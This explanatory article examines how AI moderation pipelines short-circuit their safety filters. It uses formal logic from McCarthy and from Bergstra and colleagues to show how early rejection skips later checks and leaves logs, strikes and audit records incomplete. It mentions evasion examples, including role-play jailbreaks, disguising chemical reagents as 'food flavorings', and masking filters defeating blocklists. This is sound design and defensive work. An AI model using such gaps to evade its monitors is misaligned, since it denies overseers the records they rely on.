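# Short-circuit evaluation in AI moderation pipelines: what early rejection skips and what goes unrecorded

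## How an AI moderation pipeline runs its checks

A moderation pipeline is the set of automated safety checks that an AI service runs on what users send and what the model sends back. When someone messages a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, programs other than the language model usually look for requests for weapons instructions, sexual images of children, or attempts to talk the model out of its rules. Any of these programs may stop the exchange.

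These checks take time and computing power, so many services do not run all of them on every message. If an early check rejects a message, the service skips the rest. Programmers call this short-circuit evaluation, which means evaluating conditions from left to right and stopping once the remaining ones cannot change the result. For example, given the condition "the file exists and the file is readable", most programming languages skip the second half if the first is false, because the whole condition is then false. Full evaluation means checking every condition regardless of earlier results.

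Many safety checks also write log entries, increment counters or send reports, and none of this happens when a check is skipped. This differs from a textbook short-circuit condition, where skipping the second half loses nothing.

### Kinds of filter

A filter, or check, examines a request or a response and returns a verdict of pass, reject, or error (if the filter crashed or timed out). The right entry for a filter that the pipeline never called is a fourth value, "not evaluated." This value is easy to confuse with a pass because no rejection appears in either case.

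The simplest filter is a word list, which rejects any text that contains a listed word or pattern. It takes almost no compute, but users can often evade it with unusual spellings. Services still use such lists. For example, OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) includes blocklists among the company's guardrails.

To detect known illegal material, the service computes a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, of each uploaded file and looks it up in a library of hashes of material that people have already identified as illegal. New material has no hash in the library, so hash matching alone lets it through. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes how the company also runs a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to find images that nobody has catalogued yet.

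A classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to give a text or an image a score. The operator sets the threshold above which the score counts as a rejection. Classifiers differ widely in price. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, compared classifiers that use word frequencies and run on an ordinary processor with language models retrained for the job. The cheapest retrained transformer model cost 45 times more per request than one of the word-frequency classifiers. A linear probe needs even less computation relative to the model it guards, because it only adds up, using learned weights, numbers that the model already computes while writing its answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give a figure of about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word) for a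 probe on a mid-sized model, compared with some 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

The most compute-intensive checks use a language model as a judge, which reasons about whether content breaks a written policy. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of openly available models of this type, that the time and computing power they need make them hard to use on all content. For its own internal judge, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select which content to evaluate, and sometimes runs the judge asynchronously so that the user does not have to wait. The extra computation does not always produce better decisions. OpenAI has seen classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples outperform gpt-oss-safeguard when it reasons from the policy alone.

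Every filter rejects some harmless content (false positives) and passes some harmful content (false negatives). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier and kept refining it afterwards, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a less capable model. A triggered filter therefore doesn't always lead to an outright refusal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause a task until the user has reviewed the next action.

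### Where the filters sit

Most filters check either the user's request before it reaches the model or the response after the model produces it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), adds a position in between for filters, such as linear probes, that read the model's internal signals as it works.

If a filter in front of the model rejects a request, the model never starts. Output checks are harder to time because models produce text gradually. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, a documentation page for its Guardrails software, describes two options. By default, all checks finish before the user sees anything. In streaming mode, the text appears immediately while the output checks run, so offending text may show briefly before a check stops it. Some output filters need the request as well as the response. Cunningham and colleagues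 report that attackers got models to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", a disguise that can get past a filter that reads only the response.

An offline monitor runs after the response, so it cannot withhold an answer the user already has, though it may lead the company to suspend the account. Monitoring classifiers can outperform real-time ones because they do not face the same limits on delay and computation, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). A single product can run checks at several stages. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) lists policy checks before a request reaches the image generator, a safety model that examines the inputs and then the finished picture, and offline review.

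Filters do not always run in sequence. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* mentions that the company can run several classifiers simultaneously, each on a different kind of harm. A strict sequence is therefore a simplification, but it makes skipped checks easiest to follow.

### An example chain

A hypothetical service has seven components in the fixed order L, H, J, B, M, O, W. M is the model, W only writes records, and the other five are filters.

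| | Component | What it examines | What else it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | Rate limiter | The account's recent usage | Adds one to the account's request count |
| H | Known-content match | Uploaded files | On a match, sends a report to the child-safety team |
| J | Prompt-attack classifier | The request | On a rejection, adds a strike to the account |
| B | Biological-harm classifier | The request | Logs its score; on a rejection, flags the account for review |
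| M | The model | The request | Writes the response; adds the tokens used to the account's total |
| O | Output classifier | The response, together with the request | Logs its score |
| W | Record writer | The run as a whole | Writes the audit record |

For the filters, the last column lists side effects, meaning anything a filter does besides returning a verdict, such as the strike that J adds. The term comes from programming and does not imply that the effect is minor or unwanted. Some side effects are serious. For example, OpenAI bans users who try to upload or generate child sexual abuse material and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such cases.

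A log is a running list of events that components write as they work, mostly for the engineers who maintain the system. B's score, recorded with the time, is a log entry. Rate-limit state means the stored counts of a user's requests, tokens or violations that affect later decisions. It includes L's request count, and also J's strikes if the service treats an account more strictly after a few of them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar practice, in which accounts that reach set risk thresholds in the company's monitoring may face deeper review, tighter blocking or, in the more worrying cases, suspension.

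An audit record is an account of what the service checked, decided and did, which the service keeps for others to examine later. W writes one for the example chain. A log can also serve as an audit record if it holds enough information and is kept long enough. *AgentWall* (2026), which presents a safety layer for AI agents on a user's own computer, describes a session log of this sort. Each entry gives the time, the tool or command involved, the decision, and whether it came from a policy rule or a rate limit.

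In the first of two example requests, a student uploads a photograph of a textbook page and asks why antibiotics have no effect on viruses. L finds 12 requests from this account in the past hour against a limit of 100, raises the count to 13 and passes the request. H finds no match for the photograph, and J finds no sign of an attack. B logs a score of 0.08, far below its threshold, and passes the request. M writes an answer of 350 tokens and adds them to the account's total, O passes the answer, and W writes a record with five verdicts.

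Another account sends a message that tells the model to play a character without rules and then asks how to make a pathogen spread more easily. L counts the request and passes it, and H passes it because there is no file to match. J scores the role-play text above its threshold, adds a strike to the account and rejects the message. The user gets a refusal, and B, M and O never run.

The service was right to refuse this request, but B logged no score and flagged no account. The user received a strike for trying to trick the model, while B has no record that they asked about pathogens. A colleague who later searches B's log for biological requests will not find this one.

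In the invented case, B would surely have rejected the message too. Measuring how often a later filter would agree with an earlier one requires full evaluation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports such a measurement for the company's image generator. OpenAI tested its prompt filter and its image filter separately on 685 images that broke its policies, all from prompts written to provoke violations. The prompt filter caught 529, and the image filter caught 469 of those and missed the other 60. A chain that stopped when the prompt filter rejected a request would have produced none of those 529 image-filter verdicts.

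The order of the letters doesn't determine whether W runs after a rejection. W comes last, and the chain stopped four places earlier, so on a literal reading W never runs and the attack leaves no audit record. But a programmer could just as well have written W to run however the chain ends, in which case the record would contain a rejection from J and blanks, or some other value, for B and O.

### Stopping on rejection and stopping on clearance

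The example chain follows a stop-on-rejection rule, so the first filter that rejects a request ends the chain. Many pipelines also use the reverse rule, stop on clearance, where a filter that needs little compute ends the chain if it finds nothing suspicious, and the filter that needs more compute never runs. Suppose the service splits B in two. A fast classifier checks whether a request relates to biology, and a language model acting as judge reads only the requests that do. A request for a lentil soup recipe never reaches the judge. OpenAI describes roughly this two-tier setup for GPT-5.6.

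A cascade is a chain of filters in which each filter takes more computation than the one before it, and later filters run only on what earlier ones send on. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to 2001 work by Viola and Jones on finding objects in pictures, where a layer that took little computation could quickly reject the vast majority of negative examples. "Reject" there means finding nothing of interest in that part of the picture, which is equivalent to a safety filter clearing content.

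The two rules skip checks on opposite kinds of traffic, and on very different amounts of it. Cunningham and colleagues tested their cascade on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. A linear probe screened every exchange and sent about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Out of 100,000 exchanges, about 94,500 skipped the larger classifier because the probe had cleared them. Only about 50 ended in a rejection that could have cut off any later checks, though an investigator would most want to know about those.

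Some of the 94,500 may be harmful even though a filter cleared them. Majhi and colleagues built a pipeline, GuardChain, that applies both rules at once. It has a word-pattern filter, a small classifier and a larger model, and each stage can block, allow or escalate a request. When they tested it on attacks from sources not in its training data, the classifier cleared 72% of them with high confidence, so the larger model never received them. Skipping a check after a rejection leaves the service with less information about a request it refused, but after a mistaken clearance the service answers the request and may have no sign that anything was wrong.

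Both rules can be written as conditions joined by *and*, so a single result can settle the outcome. Under stop on rejection, the service answers only if L *and* H *and* J and every later check pass. Under stop on clearance, in its simplest version, the service blocks only if the lightweight filter flags the exchange *and* the more compute-intensive filter confirms it. The programmers' term "short-circuit evaluation" fits either rule, and some designers use it. *Compliant AI Infrastructure for Regulated Finance* (2026), a framework for AI agents in financial firms, uses the term and gives a condition under which short-circuiting is sound. It calls a check dominant if, whenever the check fires for one course of action open to the agent, it fires for all of them. The system must then deny the request whatever the other checks would have returned, because no permissible option remains. The framework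 also stores the order of the checks and whichever dominant check fired, so that someone else can replay the decision.

That argument shows that skipping later checks doesn't change the decision, but it gives no reason to think that a strike, score or report from those checks would have been redundant. It therefore leaves open how well short-circuit logic describes a chain whose checks also count, log and report. It also leaves open whether the skipped checks matter to anyone who must oversee the system, such as an auditor who may have only the stored records.

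## Short-circuit logic and why the order of conditions matters

In ordinary logic, "J passes and B passes" means the same as "B passes and J passes". A truth table gives the result for each combination of verdicts, but not how they were reached. A program, however, has to evaluate one condition first and may skip the second. Computer scientists have therefore developed versions of logic in which the order of conditions matters. These versions differ in what evaluating a condition may do besides return true or false.

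### McCarthy's conditional expressions

McCarthy (1960), in *Recursive Functions of Symbolic Expressions and Their Computation by Machine, Part I*, the paper that presented the programming language LISP, introduced a notation he called the conditional expression:

(p₁ → e₁, p₂ → e₂, …, pₙ → eₙ)

The conditional expression (p₁ → e₁, p₂ → e₂, …) reads "if p₁ then e₁, otherwise if p₂ then e₂", and so on. An evaluator checks the p's from left to right, stops at the first true one and computes the matching e. It does not compute the other e's or any p's further to the right. The designers of Algol 60 rejected the arrow notation because they wanted everything new to be in English, and adopted John Backus's suggestion of "if … then … else" instead.

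McCarthy needed conditionals to leave some parts uncomputed because he used them to define functions in terms of themselves. His definition of the factorial is n! = (n = 0 → 1, T → n · (n − 1)!), where T stands for true and here means "otherwise". For n = 0, the machine returns 1 without computing the meaningless product 0 · (−1)!. If it had to compute both branches before choosing one, it would go on to (−2)!, (−3)! and so on without end.

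McCarthy notes in *A Basis for a Mathematical Theory of Computation* (1962, section "Functions Computable in Terms of Given Base Functions") that some computations run forever and that no general method can identify them in advance. He therefore allows a third outcome besides true and false, "undefined", which also covers expressions such as 0/0. A conditional expression is undefined if the machine reaches an undefined part before it finds the answer. Undefined parts that it never reaches don't affect the result. Thus (2 < 1 → 0/0, T → 3) equals 3, but (2 < 1 → 3, T → 0/0) is undefined.

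McCarthy then defined the logical connectives as conditionals. "p and q" became (p → q, T → F), meaning "if p then q, otherwise false", and "p or q" became (p → T, T → q). With U for undefined, his *and* has this truth table:

| p and q | q = T | q = F | q = U |
|---|---|---|---|
| **p = T** | T | F | U |
| **p = F** | F | F | F |
| **p = U** | U | U | U |

The four cells that involve only T and F match the ordinary table. Order matters when one condition is false and the other is undefined. "False and undefined" is false because the machine never starts on q once it finds that p is false. "Undefined and false" is undefined because the computation of p never ends, so the machine never reaches q, even though q would have made the result false. McCarthy wanted this asymmetry because it matches what a machine does when it works from left to right.

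Suppose that J rejects a message on which B would hang. If J runs first, the user gets a refusal, but if B runs first, the user waits forever unless the service has set a time limit. "Undefined" describes a filter that the program started but that never returned a verdict, so it is closest to the verdict "error". It differs from "not evaluated", which is the right entry for B when J runs first, because the program never started B.

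Other logicians filled in the table differently. *Fully Evaluated Left-Sequential Logics* (Ponse and Staudt, 2024) compares McCarthy's version with two older ones by Stephen Kleene and Dmitri Bochvar.

| | McCarthy | Kleene (strong) | Bochvar (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **F and U** | F | F | U |
| **U and F** | U | F | U |

Each column corresponds to a way of running two filters. McCarthy's fits a chain that stops at the first rejection. Kleene's fits two filters running in parallel, where a rejection from either one is enough to reject the content even if the other hangs. Bochvar's fits a service that requires both verdicts and returns no result if one is missing.

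McCarthy also pointed out that a conditional is not a function in the usual sense, because a function normally needs all its arguments before it can start. If a program collects the verdicts of J and B before combining them, both filters have already run, and no choice of connective can save the work or prevent the side effects. To short-circuit, the program must get J's verdict before deciding whether to run B.

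### Building *and* and *or* from if-then-else

In 1985 the computer scientist Tony Hoare showed that all of propositional logic (the logic of *and*, *or* and *not*) can rest on a single connective with three places, written x ◁ y ▷ z and read "if y then x else z". The condition is in the middle. Logicians also call this conditional composition. Bergstra, Ponse and Staudt (2010), in *Short-Circuit Logic*, made it the basis for a study of short-circuit evaluation, which it suits well: the program evaluates y, then either x or z, and never both. They start from four axioms:

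1. x ◁ T ▷ y = x
2. x ◁ F ▷ y = y
3. T ◁ x ▷ F = x
4. x ◁ (y ◁ z ▷ u) ▷ v = (x ◁ y ▷ v) ◁ z ▷ (x ◁ u ▷ v)

In the first two, the condition is either true or false, and that determines the branch. In the third, "if x then true else false" is equal to x. In the fourth, the condition is itself an if-then-else. The program evaluates z first, then y or u depending on the result, and that second result decides between x and v.

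The usual connectives follow as definitions. In Java and many other languages, && stands for the short-circuit *and*, and || for the short-circuit *or*.

- not x = F ◁ x ▷ T
- x && y = y ◁ x ▷ F
- x || y = T ◁ x ▷ y

So J && B is B ◁ J ▷ F, which means "if J passes, return B's verdict; otherwise, reject". This is McCarthy's definition in another notation.

The axioms are enough to prove that && is associative, which means that the grouping of conditions makes no difference as long as their order stays the same:

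- (x && y) && z = z ◁ (y ◁ x ▷ F) ▷ F, by definition
- = (z ◁ y ▷ F) ◁ x ▷ (z ◁ F ▷ F), by axiom 4
- = (z ◁ y ▷ F) ◁ x ▷ F, by axiom 2
- = x && (y && z), by definition

The proof doesn't depend on what x, y and z do when they run, so an engineer can put L and H in one module and J and B in another without changing which filters run on any request.

### Two trees with the same answers

Bergstra and colleagues compare two orders using evaluation trees. *Completeness for Two Left-Sequential Logics* (Staudt, 2012) introduced these trees as a simple way to give these expressions a meaning. Each fork is a condition, with a left branch for true and a right branch for false, and each leaf is a final result. A path from the root to a leaf is one possible run of the program.

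The tree for J && B has J at the root. If J rejects the request, the right branch leads directly to the leaf F. If J passes it, the left branch leads to B, which forks into T if B passes the request and F if B rejects it. This tree is formed by taking the tree for J alone, which has leaves T and F, and replacing the T with the tree for B. The tree for B && J has B at the root, with a right branch that ends in F and a left branch that leads to J.

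Both trees have one T leaf and two F leaves, and a request reaches the T leaf only if both filters pass it. The truth values therefore agree in every case, but the runs do not:

| J's verdict if it runs | B's verdict if it runs | Result in either order | Filters that run in J && B | Filters that run in B && J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | J, then B | B, then J |
| Pass | Reject | Reject | J, then B | B only |
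| Reject | Pass | Reject | J only | B, then J |
| Reject | Reject | Reject | J only | B only |

The role-play message about pathogens belongs in the last row. If J runs first, the account gets only a strike. If B runs first, it logs a score and flags the account for review, but the account gets no strike.

A short Perl program by Bergstra and colleagues has the same pattern. In Perl, the instruction "add one to the variable" can itself serve as a condition, which is true if the new value isn't zero. Call this condition A, and let the variable start at 0. To evaluate A && not A, Perl does the addition twice. The first A is true and sets the variable to 1. The second raises it to 2 and is also true, so "not A" is false. To evaluate not A && A, Perl does the addition once, finds that "not A" is false, and stops with the variable at 1. Both expressions are false, but if the next instruction tests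 whether the variable equals 2, the test succeeds after the first expression and fails after the second.

The table of verdicts assumes that each filter would give the same verdict anywhere in the chain. If running one condition can change the outcome of another, even the final answer may depend on their order. In Staudt's example, evaluating x makes y false from then on. Then x && y is false, but y && x may be true, because the program evaluates y before x changes it.

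### Free, memorising and static logic

Which logical laws are safe to apply depends on which side effects are possible. *Propositional logic with short-circuit evaluation* (Bergstra, Ponse and Staudt, 2018) uses "atomic side effect" to mean that evaluating one condition changes the result of a later condition in the same expression. This is narrower than "side effect" as applied to filters. A log entry that no later filter reads is a side effect of B, but not an atomic one. The three main logics in the family differ in whether they permit atomic side effects and in how much the order of conditions matters.

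**Free short-circuit logic** permits any atomic side effect. Two expressions are equal only if their evaluation trees are identical, so that the same conditions run in the same order with the same results. The logic has ten axioms:

- F = not T
- not not x = x
- x || y = not (not x && not y)
- T && x = x
- x || F = x
- F && x = F
- (x && y) && z = x && (y && z)
- not x && F = x && F
- (x && F) || y = (x || T) && y
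- (x && y) || (z && F) = (x || (z && F)) && (y || (z && F))

Staudt proved that this list is complete, meaning that the axioms can turn any expression into any other with the same tree. The first seven look familiar from ordinary logic. F && x = F holds whatever x does, because x never runs on either side. The last axiom is the part of the distributive law that still holds. If x is true, both sides evaluate y || (z && F). If x is false, both sides run z and return false.

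Idempotence (x && x = x) does not hold in free logic because the second evaluation of x may turn out differently from the first. For example, if an account has made 99 requests against a limit of 100, L passes the next request and raises the count to 100, so evaluating L again would reject that request. Commutativity (x && y = y && x) and the law x && F = F also fail.

**Memorising short-circuit logic** rules out atomic side effects. Once a condition has come out true or false, it keeps that value for the rest of the expression. To get the memorising tree, take the free tree and delete every repeated condition on a path, keeping the branch that matches its first result. The tree for a && (b && a) then becomes the tree for a && b. Five axioms suffice. Three of them are also axioms of free logic: F = not T, the definition of ||, and T && x = x. The other two are new:

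- x && (x || y) = x
- (x || y) && z = (not x && (y && z)) || (x && z)

In the second of these, if x is true, z determines the result on both sides. If x is false, y && z determines it, and the x at the far right is still false because x keeps its first value. Substituting F for y in the first new axiom gives idempotence, x && x = x, because x || F is x. The distributive law x && (y || z) = (x && y) || (x && z) also holds. Commutativity still fails, because the program evaluates a in a && F but skips it in F && a.

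B fits this description if it always gives the same verdict on the same text. The equation B && B = B then holds for the verdict but not for the log, because B && B writes two log entries for a text that passes, and B alone writes one.

**Static short-circuit logic** adds commutativity to the five memorising axioms. The result is ordinary propositional logic, in which short-circuiting is only a way to save time. All the laws in this table hold in it:

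| Law | Free | Memorising | Static |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x && y) && z = x && (y && z) | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| F && x = F | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| x && x = x | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| x && y = y && x | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| x && F = F | Fails | Fails | Holds |

The number of expressions that remain distinct shows roughly how much information static logic discards. Two conditions give 16 truth tables but 74 memorising trees, and three give 256 truth tables and 16,430 trees. In free logic the number has no upper limit, because a, a && a and a && a && a all have different trees.

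There are also logics in between. Ponse and Staudt mention one, called contractive, in which a && a equals a, but (a && b) && (a && b) does not equal a && b. This would suit a filter that gives the same verdict when run twice in a row but may change its verdict after another filter runs.

In *Non-commutative propositional logic with short-circuit evaluation*, Bergstra, Ponse and Staudt (2021) add McCarthy's third value, U (undefined), to free and memorising logic with two further laws, U && x = U and not U = U. They found a complete set of axioms for the memorising version, but the problem was still open for the free version when Ponse and Staudt wrote in 2024. Static logic cannot include U because commutativity would make F && U equal to U && F. The first is F and the second is U, so false and undefined would be the same value. An engineer who assumes that the order of filters doesn't matter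 must therefore also assume that no filter ever crashes or hangs.

Bergstra and colleagues prefer memorising logic to static logic as an account of short-circuit evaluation without side effects. They doubt that static trees are of much use, because x && y describes a sequence of steps, but under the law x && y = y && x the order of those steps makes no difference.

### A chain that always rejects

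The law x && F = F looks harmless, since anything joined by *and* to a falsehood is false. Suppose that during an emergency the operator of the example service wants to refuse every request, and adds a last rule that always rejects:

L && H && J && B && F

Nobody gets an answer, but L still counts each request, H reports known abuse images, J adds strikes, and B logs a score for every request that reaches it. If the operator puts the new rule at the front instead, the chain is F && L && H && J && B, which reduces to F by the law F && x = F. Users get the same refusals, but L, H, J and B never run. A programmer who noticed that the first chain can never pass anything, and shortened it to "reject", would switch off the reports to the child-safety team.

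Written as a conditional, x && F is F ◁ x ▷ F, or "if x then false else false". Bergstra and colleagues define static logic by adding a single axiom to those for memorising logic, F ◁ x ▷ F = F, which shortens x && F to F. From it they derive commutativity. Conversely, if order doesn't matter, then x && F = F && x = F. The two laws are therefore equivalent for conditions that keep their first value, so assuming that such filters can always be reordered also means assuming that a filter can be removed whenever its verdict makes no difference.

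Two weaker laws hold even in free logic. The first is `not x && F = x && F`. On both sides x runs and the result is false, and reversing x's verdict doesn't undo anything x did. The second is `(x && F) || y = (x || T) && y`, where x runs on both sides but y alone decides the result. A chain containing `(B || T)` uses B this way, so B runs and logs its score, and the request goes on to the next filter even if B rejects it.

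### When every condition runs

Java has a second pair of operators, & and |, which always evaluate both sides. J && B skips B after J rejects, but J & B still runs it, so a single character in the source code can determine whether B writes a log entry. The difference is easier to see in Ada, where the short-circuit forms are "and then" and "or else", while plain "and" and "or" evaluate both sides.

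Staudt studied the logic of these connectives under the name fully evaluated left-sequential logic, where "left-sequential" means that the conditions run from left to right. In the tree for J & B, both branches from J lead to B. If J passes the request, B's verdict is the result. If J rejects it, B still runs, but both its branches end in F. Every path through the tree has the same length because every condition always runs.

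Under full evaluation, F & x no longer equals F, because x now runs. Instead, x & F = F & x becomes a law, since x runs and the result is false on both sides. Grouping still makes no difference. In the free version, x & x = x and x & y = y & x still fail, because one condition may change the outcome of the next.

Ponse and Staudt extended this into a family of logics parallel to the short-circuit ones. One member, conditional fully evaluated logic, has no close match in the chains discussed so far. In it, x & y = y & x holds but x & F = F still fails, so the order of the conditions no longer matters, but which ones ran still does. This would suit an investigator who needs to know that both J and B examined a message and doesn't care which came first. With &&, the first law could not hold while the second failed, because changing the order also changes which filters the program skips. If x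 & F = F is added, the logic becomes static, and the difference between & and && disappears.

Full evaluation needs no new machinery, because && and || are enough to define it:

x & y = (x || (y && F)) && y

With J as x and B as y, J rejects the role-play message and adds a strike, so the program moves on to B && F. B runs, logs its score and flags the account, but F makes the result false whatever B's verdict. The bracket is therefore false, and the final && stops before B can run a second time. If J had passed the message, the bracket would have been true without running B, and B would have run once at the end. In both cases B runs exactly once, and the request passes only if both filters pass it.

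Staudt argues for full evaluation on the grounds that it makes side effects easier to predict. Every condition in an expression runs, so to work out the system's resulting state, one needs to know only what each condition does to it. Under short-circuit evaluation, one must also know each condition's result, because that determines which one runs next. The advantage is smaller for a filter like J, because one still has to know whether J rejected the message to know whether it added a strike. But with full evaluation, J's verdict no longer affects whether B logs a score.

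Full evaluation takes extra computation and can run into errors that an early stop would have avoided. Bergstra and colleagues give the condition (b ≠ 0) && (a/b > 18.5), in which the first half protects the second from a division by zero. With & in place of &&, the program would attempt the division even when b is zero. In Ponse and Staudt's three-valued version, F & U is therefore U, as in Bochvar's logic. If J rejects a message and B then crashes on it, the chain has no result, although J's verdict alone was enough for a refusal. When errors are possible, even full evaluation does not guarantee that every filter runs. An undefined condition ends the evaluation immediately, so B never starts if J crashes.

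A program can also mix the two kinds, and Staudt defines a logic that contains both. In the example chain, L && (J & B) would reject an account over its limit without running either classifier, and would run both classifiers on everything else, barring a crash.

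## When two filters can be swapped without changing anything

Whether two filters can be swapped depends on what each reads and writes, so the model has to include the service's stored state as well as the verdicts. Free short-circuit logic and static logic don't help an engineer decide whether to move a particular filter forward because it is faster, since J && B never equals B && J in the first and always does in the second.

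A filter can be treated as a function:

f(request, state) = (verdict, request′, state′)

It takes a request and the stored state (counters, strikes, flags and logs). It returns a verdict, a request that it may have rewritten and a state that it may have changed. J, for example, never rewrites the request, and when it rejects one it returns a state with one more strike. Running f and then g with a stop on rejection takes three steps:

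1. Compute f(request, state) = (v, request′, state′).
2. If v is a pass, return g(request′, state′).
3. Otherwise return (v, request′, state′) and never compute g.

Two filters commute if running them in either order always gives the same verdict, the same final state, and, for a request that passes, the same final text.

No published paper appears to apply short-circuit logic to moderation chains, so this model is an original application. Some guardrail research leaves out state altogether. For instance, *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) describes filters that score a text and compare the score with a threshold. The closest work, *One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026), covers checks that an AI agent's action must pass before it goes ahead. Those checks have their own state, such as a remaining budget, but they all run, and the strictest response applies. The function also resembles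 the filters in Guardy (2026), an open-source guardrail library. Each Guardy filter returns a possibly changed text, a report and an error value, though any counters stay hidden inside the filter.

### Rejection as an exception

A rejection in a moderation chain skips the remaining filters, just as an exception in a program skips the steps that would have followed. Wadler (1995), in *Monads for functional programming*, shows how to get this behaviour in a language whose functions can only take arguments and return results. Every step returns either a value or an error. A combining rule passes a value from the first step to the second, but if the first step returns an error, the rule returns that error without running the second. Programmers call this the error monad, where "monad" is the general term for a rule that chains steps together.

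Wadler adds a counter in the same style, with each step taking the old count and returning the new one along with its value. Computing (1972 ÷ 2) ÷ 23 from a count of 0 gives the answer and the number of divisions as the pair (42, 2). These examples treat errors and counters separately, but a moderation chain needs both, which can be combined in two ways. In (1972 ÷ 2) ÷ 0, the first division succeeds and the second fails. A program can return the error with the current count, 1, or it can return the error alone and restore the starting count, as a database does when it undoes a failed transaction. The filter model takes the first option because J's strike must be kept after the rejection that caused it.

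### The four combinations of verdicts

Suppose filters J and B each have a counter that goes up by one whenever that filter runs, and neither filter reads the other's counter. Both counters start at zero, and (1, 0) means that J ran and B did not.

| J's verdict if it runs | B's verdict if it runs | Overall verdict in either order | State after J, then B | State after B, then J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
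| Pass | Pass | Pass | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Pass | Reject | Reject | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Reject | Pass | Reject | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Reject | Reject | Reject | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

As before, the order of the filters never changes the overall verdict, but it changes the final state in every row except the one where both filters pass. J and B do not commute, even though neither filter reads anything the other writes and neither verdict influences the other. The pipeline stops when a filter rejects, so the first filter's verdict decides whether the second one runs.

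This is consistent with a law that Wadler gives for counters, which assumes that a computation m finishes normally. The law says that adding one and then running m is the same as running m and then adding one, as long as m does nothing else to the state. If m can throw an exception, adding one first always increases the count, but if m runs first, the addition may never happen.

How often the order matters depends on when the filters write:

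| When each filter raises its counter | Cases in which the final state depends on the order |
|---|---|
| Every time it runs | At least one filter rejects |
| Only when it rejects | Both filters reject |
| Only when it passes | Exactly one filter rejects |

In the example chain, J adds a strike only when it rejects, while B logs a score every time it runs. Their order therefore matters in the two rows where J rejects. If the service undid all changes after a rejection, J and B would commute, since every rejected request would leave the state at (0, 0). But every strike would then be erased, and B's log would have no entries for rejected requests.

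The table also treats all rejections as the same verdict. If the verdict names the filter that rejected, it depends on the filters' order whenever both would reject. *ChannelGuard* (2026), a defence for systems of several AI agents, assigns each run to the first layer that stopped it, so a layer's tally of blocked attacks depends partly on its position. Designers of the programming language Haskell faced the same problem with a sum whose two halves raise different exceptions. As *imprecise exceptions* (1999) explains, the usual solution is to fix the order of evaluation, which determines the exception the program reports. Haskell compilers change that order to make programs faster, so the designers proposed defining the meaning of such a sum as the set of both exceptions.

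### Running every check and collecting the errors

In 2008 Conor McBride and Ross Paterson described a looser way to combine steps, the applicative functor. In the error monad, the second step may depend on the first step's value, so it cannot start without one. In an applicative combination, the program fixes both steps in advance, so it can run the second even if the first fails, and then join their errors. Programmers often call this validation. A web form built on the error monad shows an error for a missing surname, and shows one for the invalid postcode only after the user has fixed the surname. With validation, it shows both errors at once.

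Validation is full evaluation that returns a list of reasons instead of just "false". The role-play message about pathogens comes back as "rejected by J and B", and the counters end at (1, 1) in all four rows, whichever filter runs first. J and B now commute, provided the order of the errors in the list doesn't matter.

Besanson proves a similar result for verdicts. Each check returns one of five responses, listed here from least to most restrictive (admit, substitute, degrade, escalate and block), and the system takes the most restrictive one returned. If no check rewrites the action, reordering the checks or counting a response twice doesn't change the combined response, and adding a check can't make it more permissive. A program confirmed this for every sequence of one to four responses, in 17,151 tests. The proof covers only the combined response, not what the checks write.

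With validation, the second filter cannot work on text that the first one has rewritten. Guardy therefore divides its filters into two phases. Filters that may rewrite the text run first, one after another, and a block ends the run. Slower filters that can only pass or block then run in parallel on the final text. A block in this phase cancels the other filters, so which reports are produced can depend on which filter finishes first.

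### Conditions for a safe swap

Under a stop on rejection, swapping two filters leaves the verdict and the text unchanged if three conditions hold:

- Neither filter rewrites a part of the request that the other reads or rewrites.
- Neither filter, when it passes a request, changes any state that the other reads.
- Both filters always return a verdict, and never crash or hang.

The second condition covers only requests that a filter passes. It doesn't need to cover rejections, because a rejection ends the chain and the other filter never reads what the rejecting filter wrote for that request.

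The final state is also unchanged if, in addition, at least one of these is true:

- Neither filter writes anything to the state.
- Neither filter ever rejects, and the result of their writes doesn't depend on the order.
- Each filter writes only when it rejects, and the two never reject the same request.

Compiler research has long relied on being able to swap two steps when neither writes data. Wadler separates computations that only read stored data from those that may change it, and shows that read-only computations can run in either order or in parallel. In *Algebraic Foundations for Effect-Dependent Optimisations*, Kammar and Plotkin discuss a similar rule for program steps labeled with their possible effects. A compiler may swap two steps if their labels list only reading. An engineer could label filters in the same way.

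*Deriving Program Logics from Distributive Monoidal Categories* (2025), a mathematical study of tests in programs, gives a related condition. Two tests joined by *and* can be swapped if both are total. A test is total if running it and then returning true whatever its result is equivalent to returning true without running it. This is the law F ◁ x ▷ F = F with true in place of false. B isn't total, because running it leaves a score in the log.

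Two filters that never reject can be swapped if both orders leave the same state, but this condition is easy to break by accident. Filters that add to counters produce the same totals in either order. But if they append to a shared log, swapping them changes the order of the entries, and anyone comparing the two states has to decide whether that counts as a difference.

### A filter that masks personal data

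The order of two filters can change the verdict as well as the records. Guardy includes a filter that replaces email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers with placeholders. Suppose an operator's word list contains a known fraudster's email address, and a user sends a message that mentions it. The service blocks the message if the word list runs first. If the masking filter runs first, it replaces the address before the word list is checked, and the message passes that check.

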